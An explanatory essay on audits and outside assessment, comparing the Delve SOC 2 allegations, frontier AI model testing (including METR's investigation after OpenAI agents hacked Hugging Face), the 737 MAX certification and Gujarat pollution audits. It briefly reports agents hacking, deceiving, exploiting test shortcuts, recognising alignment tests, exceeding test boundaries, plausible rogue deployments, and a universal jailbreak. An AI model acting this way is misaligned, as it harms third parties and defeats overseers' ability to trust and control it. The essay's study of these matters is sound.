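In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up, of selling fake compliance. Delve's software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded it after dropping out of MIT in 2023, and investors had valued it at $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In *Delve* (2026), the writer, who used the name DeepDelver and had worked for a Delve customer, described how easily a buyer in a hurry accepts weak evidence. Delve first asked for $15,000. When the customer mentioned a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. The full $6,000 would have covered the test at only $30 an hour, with nothing left for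 the rest of the package.

The main evidence is a leaked collection of 494 SOC 2 reports, many of them drafts. DeepDelver found the same awkward sentence about security software in 493 of them. All 259 Type II reports contained the same claim that the auditor could not test four controls because no relevant event had occurred. According to the reports, for example, no client had reported a security incident, lost a customer or made a significant change to its key staff. DeepDelver also alleges that drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before clients had described their systems, and that audit firms signed them without independent checks.

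Delve denied this in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. It said independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and that similar wording is normal because clients adopt a common set of controls. It also said its templates, such as pre-filled minutes of board meetings, were only starting points for customers to edit.

Kaushik later apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* and admitted that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve offered free repeat audits, dropped some audit firms and stopped all automation that interacted with auditors' work. Kaushik also called the leak a targeted cyberattack and said the posts mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed Delve from its directory, and Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*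 reports that several clients announced they were moving to competitors.

These remain allegations by an anonymous author. But Delve's explanation accounts for identical controls and tests much better than for identical findings. If each of 259 companies had a 5% chance of a significant change in key staff during the period, the chance that none of them had one would be about two in a million. Neither of Delve's statements addresses this. How the leaker obtained the files matters legally but doesn't change what they contain.

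The case also shows why buyers rarely notice copied reports. Each customer sees one report, which may look careful and specific. The copying becomes obvious only when somebody compares several, and only a restricted set of readers can see SOC 2 reports. Journal of Accountancy quotes Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, describing template reports that differ only in the client's logo.

### How to make a bad product fail

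The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the rules for SOC 2, has started to compare SOC 2 reports. Accounting firms in its review programme have another firm check their work every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes a May 2026 alert to these reviewers. Reviewers who see warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, may pick about five reports by different partners and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. They can then judge the work "nonconforming" and require the firm to correct its practices.

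This is a sensible answer to copied reports, but a careless firm could sign thousands of them in three years. The approach would also miss a firm that varied its wording. A reviewer could catch that by repeating a few of the tests on the client's systems, which would cost more but be much harder to evade.

In the earlier example, a real test would change who applies for the seal. Suppose the shop that sells its customers' addresses has an 80% chance of failing and must pay the $8,000 fee either way. Its expected gain before the fee falls from $20,000 to $4,000, which is less than the fee, so it has no financial reason to apply. The famous shop might have a 95% chance of passing, so it would apply if the seal were worth more than about $8,400 to it. The seal could become worth that much if customers learned that bad shops fail. The certifier would also have to record every attempt, so that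 the bad shop couldn't quietly retake the test until it passed.

Edelman suggests making certifiers liable when they carelessly certify an untrustworthy company, and publishing the complaints they receive. Liability is the stronger remedy because it makes a false certificate expensive for its issuer. But it might also drive good certifiers away from AI, where even a careful test can miss a rare failure, so courts would have to judge the care taken as well as the outcome. Publishing complaints costs less, and would have revealed much sooner that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints and required no changes.

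Buyers can act without waiting for either. Zeltser recommends checking which agent, model version, tools and data an AIUC-1 audit covered, and asking for the latest quarterly results. For SOC 2, the Journal of Accountancy advises asking how the accountant chose samples and whether the tests fit the company's own risks. The hospital could include these questions in its tender, reserve the right to speak to the auditor, and reject any report that does not cover the hiring tool it is buying. A supplier that had bought the cheapest report would then have to pay for a second one.

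## How outsiders test a frontier developer

The hospital can demand a better report on its hiring tool, but neither the hospital nor the seller can see inside the language model the tool runs on. Only the model's developer can let an outsider examine it. The developer therefore negotiates with the assessor over the assessment's questions, the assessor's access and time, and the publication of results. It can use each of these terms to influence the outcome without asking anyone to change a finding.

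### METR's six days at OpenAI

After its agents worked together to hack Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in enough detail for readers to follow the work from contract to report.

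METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI asked for the question on whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour, and it chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. Because of these exclusions, the investigation cannot show whether OpenAI can prevent a repeat.

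Three investigators, one of them from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the main model in the attack, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either. The company gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and nine of its researchers answered questions.

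An assessor who relies on the developer's records has to check whether any are missing. METR randomly sampled 100 of the agents' messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that it had records of slightly more than 90% of the relevant activity. The sample size gives a margin of error of about five percentage points, and the check also relied on OpenAI, which had supplied the messages METR sampled from.

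The original plan allowed two days. After METR pointed out gaps in its data, OpenAI invited the team back twice, for six days in all, and provided a much larger set of transcripts. This extra access greatly improved the investigation, but OpenAI chose whether to grant it. The investigators still did not manage to repeat some of their earlier experiments on the fuller data.

METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. It needed the models to help analyze 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, because three people could not read them all in six days. OpenAI therefore also controlled the speed of the analysis through METR's usage limit, which it raised from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. If the transcripts averaged ten million tokens, reading them all once would take more than five hours at the first limit and about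 half an hour at the second.

The analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that its summaries often presented the attacking agents' view of events as fact, and one did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR saw no sign that the model was lying but could not rule it out. A second analysis with another company's open-weight model, run on OpenAI's computers, would have provided a check without sending confidential transcripts to a competitor.

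### Corrections, redactions and publication

METR could publish the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states on the first page that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers can't check this, but METR risks its reputation if it is false.

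OpenAI's comments also led METR to correct the draft and edit its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. A company should be able to correct factual errors, but changes in emphasis can soften a report without making any sentence false. Brundage and colleagues propose including the company's objections and the auditor's replies in the final record where appropriate, so that readers can judge the changes.

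METR says it depends on good relations with developers and worried that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It says these concerns affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the copy on the LessWrong forum, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the access and editorial independence that American crash investigators have.

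Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted looser terms for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, the companies had no right to approve the final report.

### How the harness changes the result

METR studied the Hugging Face attack mainly through transcripts. An assessor who tests a live model must also choose a harness, and the right choice depends on the claim the test is meant to support. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of claim. To find out the most a model can do, the assessor should use the strongest realistic harness and budget. To compare models, it should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same and fix the harnesses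 in advance. To test safeguards, it should use the strongest attack that the expected attacker has the resources to carry out.

A small token budget can make a dangerous model look harmless. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget for simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the 100-million limit. OpenAI recommends describing such a result as a lower bound and reporting the expected cost of each success. Even at a 5% success rate, if each attempt costs $20, a criminal would need only about 20 attempts and $400 to complete an attack.

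Careless scoring can also overstate ability. In METR's test of GPT-5.4, the model at first appeared able to complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

OpenAI advises assessors on how to get the best performance from its models, and asks them to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its own coding tool. This makes sense because developers know their models best. But a developer that wanted a low score on a dangerous ability could withhold its most effective techniques. An assessor could detect this by comparing its results with the developer's internal ones, if the developer shared them.

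The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, published an account of outside testing nine months before OpenAI did. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three jobs for an outsider: checking the developer's own tests, testing the model with different methods, and supplying expertise or staff the developer lacks. The Forum acknowledges that the last has less to do with evaluating safety claims. An outside "assessment" may therefore only be help with the developer's own testing.

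OpenAI's guidance is more useful to someone reading a report. OpenAI asks assessors to state the claim, the harness, the budget and the number of attempts, and to explain how they checked for contamination, refusals, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance. But both documents leave the developer in control of the engagement. The Forum has developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and OpenAI sets no minimum time or access. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, want auditors to be free to widen their inquiry if they find something unexpected.

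### What each kind of access reveals

| Access | What an assessor can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the released product treats an ordinary customer | Whether a refusal hides a dangerous ability |
| Versions without safeguards | What the model can do if its safeguards fail | Abilities that the assessor's prompts did not bring out |
| Word probabilities and further training | How likely a rare answer is, and whether a little training brings out a hidden ability | Faults that only an examination of the internals would expose |
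| Full model internals | Whether direct interference with the model's workings exposes behaviour that prompts miss | How the company uses and guards the model |
| Training records | What the model had a chance to learn, including test answers | How much of it the model learned |
| Staff interviews and decision records | Whether staff followed the company's safety rules | What the model can do, and what staff left out |

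Testers who can see a model's word probabilities can avoid much of the testing required by the rule of three. They can read the chance of a one-word answer from a single query instead of estimating it from thousands of trials. That probability applies to only one prompt, so they still need to test a wide range of prompts.

A model's written reasoning can also make a reassuring result less convincing. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, which suggests it was not underperforming on purpose. But in 52% of the samples from this test, its reasoning showed clear signs that it recognised an alignment test, so its answers are weaker evidence of how it would behave outside tests.

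Charnock and colleagues suggest giving outside testers more access to a model when the stakes are higher. Prompts and answers may be enough to test a minor update, but after a large jump in ability, testers should also be able to see the model's word probabilities and train it further. Charnock and colleagues would consider giving testers full access to the model's internals when the decision to release it depends on the result.

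Testing without safeguards is risky. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had reported incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. An assessor who asks for a more dangerous version of a model therefore needs secure systems to run it on.

### Government testers

Governments also test models, usually by agreement with the developer. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in early 2026, while its American counterpart, CAISI, had far less. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse, it found a "universal jailbreak", a single attack pattern that worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. It then used Codex to build a harness that applied the pattern automatically through long tasks.

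OpenAI's playbook reports this finding but not how long the test took, although it recommends that assessors report the time they spent. Charnock and colleagues say the institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, compared with the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice. They add that assessors with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed.

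A short test can expose a bad safeguard, because one successful attack is enough. A week without a successful attack is much weaker evidence that the safeguard works, since the testers may simply have run out of time. But a longer test can delay the release, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so that the assessor ends up testing a version that customers never receive.

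### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. Their cost estimates are very rough, and they assumed heavy investment from early 2026 when they estimated dates for the two highest levels.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit should catch | Cost and readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
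| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions and limited internal information | Most of what the company says | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | $300,000 to $600,000; feasible |
| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to internals, logs and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Careless practices; selective reporting of test results | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
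| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models, records and decisions | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Possibly several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That nobody has an unknown way to evade the checks | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Possibly several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

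After three weeks of testing, an AAL-1 auditor might report no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the company followed its rules for releasing the model. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 for the leading ones. Illinois auditors will have no express right to test a model, so they might not even reach AAL-1.

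The audit levels would stop a company from using the same word for a three-week review and a three-year one. But each level combines several requirements, such as time and access, that can vary separately. METR's investigators at OpenAI read unredacted transcripts and questioned nine researchers, which goes beyond a basic AAL-1 audit, but they had six days, and AAL-2 requires months. An audit report should therefore state the auditors' time and access as well as the level.

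### Auditing the company as well as the model

An auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the company's risks. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe several ways it can happen. A company might have a well-guarded public chatbot while its staff use a more capable version with access to internal servers. Its safeguards might block a harmful request in one conversation but miss the same request when someone splits it into harmless-looking pieces across several accounts. Or a thief might copy the model and run it without the filters the auditor tested.

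Some proposals would have auditors examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Computing records can reveal a large training run that the company did not mention. Interviews can show whether staff who raise safety concerns can delay a release.

Recent events support the argument that outsiders need to examine more than public products. OpenAI had never intended to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so an audit of its public products would not have covered it. METR looked inside companies for its Frontier Risk Report. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the main conclusion, that AI agents in use at the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR could not have reached that conclusion from public products, because the conclusion depends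 on how the companies use and monitor models internally.

### Cost, secrecy and checklists

The most obvious objection to deep audits is their cost. Brundage and colleagues reply that lower-risk companies can use lower audit levels and that automation should reduce the cost. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold in the American laws, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues concede that even a basic audit could lead a small start-up to abandon a product. Their estimates may be too low for complicated cases, since METR's credits alone cost as much as they expect a whole AAL-1 audit to cost.

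Developers also worry that outside testing will expose their secrets. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and an auditor who works for several companies may carry ideas from one to another. Charnock and colleagues recommend interfaces that keep the model on the developer's servers, temporary accounts, and supervised rooms for reading documents. Financial auditors and merger advisers already handle confidential information under similar rules. More ambitious methods would let an assessor test a model while both sides keep their secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

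Assessors also need to keep their test questions secret. A developer that records the questions can train its next model on them, which makes later tests less reliable. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to promise not to do this, and they want developers to commit not to view, keep or train on test material without the assessor's consent.

The third objection is that auditors will just tick boxes. Companies might learn to satisfy the criteria without becoming safer, and criteria that take years to revise would soon be out of date for new models. Brundage and colleagues propose to fix the goals of an audit but let auditors change their methods. They also want a body to oversee auditors, which could have a second auditor repeat some of the work. This would help, but inspectors have repeatedly criticised American accounting firms for box-ticking, so inspection alone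 does not prevent it. Many of the paper's co-authors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo, that assess AI and would gain business from its proposals.

### When a report expires

A report can go out of date even if the developer never retrains the model, because a new tool, a looser filter or a switch to a cheaper model for some customers can change how the product behaves. Suppose a developer makes one change a week, and each has a 5% chance of invalidating a finding. The finding would have about an even chance of still being valid after three months and a 7% chance after a year.

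Assessors often can't tell when a developer has changed the system they are testing. Brundage and colleagues report that developers have updated models during an evaluation and, when their systems were overloaded, swapped in weaker versions without notice. They propose that every certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes.

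Brundage and colleagues propose continuous monitoring, which would help detect such changes, while a company's governance would need review only once or twice a year. One monitoring method sends a model the same queries repeatedly and compares the pattern of its answers, its "fingerprint", with earlier ones. This may reveal that the developer has altered the model itself, but researchers have hardly studied whether it can detect a new system prompt or filter.

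Automatic checks also produce false alarms. Suppose a monitor gives a model 500 tasks a day, drawn at random from a large pool, and the model's true score is 80%. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever the day's score is outside the 95% margin of about 3.5 points, it will raise about 18 false alarms a year even if the model hasn't changed. Widening the margin to 5.4 points cuts that to about one a year, but the monitor will then miss many smaller changes. The auditor and the developer need to agree on the margin before monitoring starts, because a developer facing an alarm has an incentive to argue that the change is too small to matter.

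## Delegated inspection in aviation

An outsider who tests a frontier AI model depends on the developer for access, records and explanations. Aviation regulators have depended on aircraft makers in much the same way for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees check the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. US airlines had an excellent safety record under this system, but in 2018 and 2019 two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed abroad within five months, killing 346 people.

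### How an aircraft gets its certificate

The maker and the regulator first agree on the certification basis, the set of rules the design must meet. A new design has to meet the latest rules, but a derivative of an older aircraft may keep some older rules for parts that the changes don't affect. The 737 MAX had to meet a mixture of rules, some dating back to 1967, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities.

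Engineers then list the ways each system could fail and classify each failure by its effect. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how rigorously the maker must develop any software involved.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Less control or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
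| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, perhaps a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

The aircraft maker supports its case for certification with analysis, simulator sessions and flight tests. If the regulator accepts the evidence, it issues a type certificate for the design. Each aircraft built to that design needs its own airworthiness certificate, and later design changes also need approval.

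### Arguing for one in a billion

Nobody can measure a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours before an aircraft enters service. By the rule of three, the test would require three billion flight hours without a failure, or more than 800 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often the failures would coincide. If a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours, two unrelated sensors will do so in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

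That calculation depends on the two failures being independent. If one in a hundred failures of the first sensor has a cause that also affects the second, such as a shared manufacturing fault, both will fail together once in 10 million hours, which is a hundred times too often for a catastrophic failure.

Software doesn't wear out at a measurable rate, so engineers base the case for its safety on how it was developed. At level A, for example, tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. This evidence gives good reason to believe that the program meets its specification, but the specification may still be wrong.

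### Boeing employees who work for the FAA

The FAA delegates checks to authorized representatives, Boeing employees who decide on the agency's behalf whether a design meets the rules. They know the aircraft far better than most government engineers could. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that most aviation authorities delegate in some form because it gives them access to expertise. The review also concludes that too few FAA specialists worked on the 737 MAX, possibly because the office that oversaw Boeing was short of resources. It found that some of the office's engineers had limited knowledge of key technical aspects.

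In late 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. By March 2017, when it approved the aircraft, it had delegated all 91, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. The international panel objected that the FAA knew too little about one crucial system to assess Boeing's work on it independently, though it did not consider the proportion of delegated plans unsafe in itself. A regulator can delegate most of the work only if it knows enough to recognise what it should check itself.

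### How MCAS became a "major" hazard

The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

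Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains that Boeing expected pilots to notice the stabiliser moving and counter it immediately. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the pilots did not hear or see the other warnings that such a fault sets off.

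The assumed reaction time was four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to respond. This figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect, and the international panel found no studies to support it. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, or just over one degree in four seconds. But the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

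Those extra seconds matter to the safety case because moving a failure from "major" to "catastrophic" makes the maximum allowed failure rate 10,000 times lower. Under the FAA's fail-safe principle, no single failure should cause a catastrophe, so Boeing could hardly have justified relying on one sensor.

The panel also questioned a calculation for another MCAS failure, which Boeing classed as "hazardous". Boeing multiplied the chance of the failure by a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight range. MCAS could therefore fail this way once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit of one in 10 million. According to the panel, the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this kind of calculation.

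### What the FAA did not know

In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They wrote in their notes that calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid this because its customer Southwest Airlines did not want to put experienced 737 pilots through simulator training. A Boeing representative acting for the FAA agreed to the plan.

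Boeing originally designed MCAS for certain high-speed manoeuvres. In March 2016 it extended the system to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser further. Hours after its managers approved the change, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Transportation Committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

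Boeing reassessed the hazard in 2016 and again concluded that a pilot reaction slower than ten seconds would be catastrophic. It gave the FAA neither this assessment nor an earlier analysis that listed a sensor failure as potentially catastrophic but extremely unlikely. The FAA's test pilots knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but the FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment did not know this and recommended delegating oversight of the system to Boeing.

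The House committee's report, written by Democratic staff, is the harshest of the official inquiries and accuses the FAA of "regulatory capture". The more restrained *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), from the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. I think this second finding is more worrying for AI, because an auditor who checked only whether Boeing had followed the process could have passed the company.

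### Two crashes and a weak first fix

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem, and the crew used the cut-out switches to turn off electric power to the stabiliser and landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but not that the crew had used the switches. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft without that information. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and all 189 people on board died.

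Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual. The order left the software unchanged and relied on pilots to react correctly, as Boeing's original assessment had. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX gave a false reading soon after take-off. The flight data suggest that the crew used the cut-out switches, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. They also suggest that the crew later restored the power, and MCAS activated again. All 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

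### Delegation since the crashes

The FAA approved the redesigned MAX in November 2020 and did not let Boeing's representatives decide whether the design changes complied with the rules, according to HSToday. But Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. According to Brundage and colleagues, the Act limits self-certification of safety-critical systems, strengthens protection for whistleblowers, and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. An older weakness in the rule on derivative aircraft remains, and the watchdog still lists its recommendation to update that rule as open.

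The FAA's approval of the smaller MAX-7 in August 2026 gives some idea of how the work has changed. After almost a decade of review, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, crew alerts and how pilots interact with the aircraft. It also required changes to the flight-control software and the alerting system.

Boeing has meanwhile regained its separate authority to issue airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft, which it lost for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks, and the FAA (2026) saw comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own. In July 2026, the FAA returned the task to Boeing for all MAX and 787 aircraft.

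Comparing alternating weeks is sensible, and AI regulators could copy the method by checking a random share of an assessor's cases themselves. But Boeing knew that the FAA was watching, and the comparison covered only whether workers had built the aircraft properly. It could not have exposed the design fault in MCAS, which was present even in correctly built MAX aircraft.

Pressure on Boeing's representatives has also continued. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure". ArcaMax reports that in September 2025 the FAA announced a $3.1 million penalty, partly because a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to sign off on a MAX.

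### When certification fails

Aviation relies on accident investigation as well as certification. The NTSB neither writes the rules nor certifies aircraft, so its investigators have no earlier approval of their own to defend. In September 2019, while Indonesia and Ethiopia were still leading the investigations into the 737 MAX crashes, the NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations on assumptions about how pilots respond and on cockpit warnings. It cannot compel the FAA to act on its recommendations, but it publishes them so others can see whether the FAA does.

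Confidential reporting can reveal a fault before anyone dies. NASA has collected reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics since 1976 and removes their names before sharing the information. The FAA normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, unless they involve a crime or an accident. One more sentence in the maintenance log after the Lion Air flight on 28 October could have helped the next crew.

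Once a regulator identifies a fault, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which requires every operator of the affected aircraft type to correct it. This is much stronger than the optional updates many software companies offer. However, the order issued after the Lion Air crash shows that a compulsory fix still depends on a correct diagnosis.

### How well the precedent fits AI

Aircraft engineers largely agree on what counts as a failure and how serious it is. AI developers have no such agreement, partly because people use the same model for many purposes. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, avoids much of this difficulty by limiting which systems it considers. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist or work with people, and assumes that the model stops learning before approval. The maker must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the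 training data represent them, and explain the system's outputs well enough for the crew to use them. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications that build on this guidance. A melanoma tool could meet similar demands, but a general-purpose chatbot has no comparable limits on its use.

MCAS also shows the risk of relying on human oversight. Boeing's classification assumed that an alert pilot would correct the software within seconds. The seller of a hiring tool may call an error minor because a recruiter can overrule it. An assessor should test that claim with busy recruiters who don't know the tool is about to fail.

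Aircraft designs change slowly. The 737 MAX took nearly five years from application to approval, while AI developers may change a product every week. Even so, a late change to MCAS escaped proper review. The international panel found that the rules for derivative aircraft dealt well with separate changes but poorly with their combined effects. AI assessors face this problem more often, because a new model, a new tool and a looser filter may each be harmless until a developer combines them.

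Aviation has also learned from decades of accidents. The Senate Commerce Committee cites a 95% fall in the US death rate per passenger over the 20 years before 2018. AI systems produce records faster than aircraft do, but no investigator has powers comparable to those in aviation to collect them across the industry. METR needed OpenAI's invitation to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Many AI harms are also harder to notice than a plane crash. A hospital, for example, may never learn that its hiring tool rejected the best applicant.

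The closest parallel with AI is regulators' dependence on the maker's experts. Brundage and colleagues conclude from the MAX that auditors must be independent of the companies they assess, and that an agency without enough expertise may become a "rubber stamp". Independence would have protected Boeing's representatives from pressure by their employer, but it would not have given an outside auditor the ten-second test result, which Boeing had no duty to submit. Requiring AI developers to disclose any internal result that contradicts an assumption in the safety case would help both government inspectors and private auditors, if they had the expertise to understand it.

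## Who pays the assessor, and what payment does to the result

Boeing paid the salaries of the employees who checked its designs for the FAA. An outside assessor is more independent, but in most industries the company under examination still chooses the assessor and pays the fee. An assessor that reports failures may lose the company's business to a more lenient competitor. Concern for its reputation and the threat of lawsuits discourage leniency, and experience in pollution control, credit ratings and accounting gives some idea of which pressure is stronger.

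### What an honest report costs

Suppose an assessor makes a profit of $400,000 a year from one client and expects to keep that client for five more years. If reporting a serious failure brings a 50% chance of losing the client, reporting it costs the assessor $1 million on average. Hiding the failure could also cost money, through lawsuits and lost business if someone discovers it. If that happens in one case in 20, honesty is more profitable only when discovery would cost the assessor more than $20 million. Only a firm worth at least that much, such as a large one with a valuable name, could lose such a sum.

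Few assessors make this calculation deliberately. Brundage and colleagues warn that bias towards a paying client can be unconscious. An assessor who needs the client may find its explanations more convincing.

### A randomised test in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent the results to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, the rules barred an audit firm from examining the same plant for more than three years in a row, required its teams to be recertified every two years, and allowed the board to strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports.

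Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The average plant in the ordinary system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the board in 2009 and 2010, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, about half of which were randomly assigned to new rules.

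| | Ordinary audits | Audits under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees; in the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 depending on accuracy |
| Repeat measurements | None that affected the auditor | Unannounced, for 20% of readings |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

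Staff from engineering colleges made the repeat measurements, or "backchecks", typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The auditors knew that one reading in five would get a backcheck, but not which ones. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

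Towards the end of the experiment, the researchers ran backchecks at plants under the ordinary rules, without telling the auditors. About 56% of the backcheck readings were within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported about 85% within them. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), 59% of plants broke the limit on particulates (soot and dust), but ordinary audits reported violations at only 7% of plants.

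The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 81%. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the share of readings they reported as compliant was about 18 percentage points lower at plants under the new rules, so better auditors were not the explanation.

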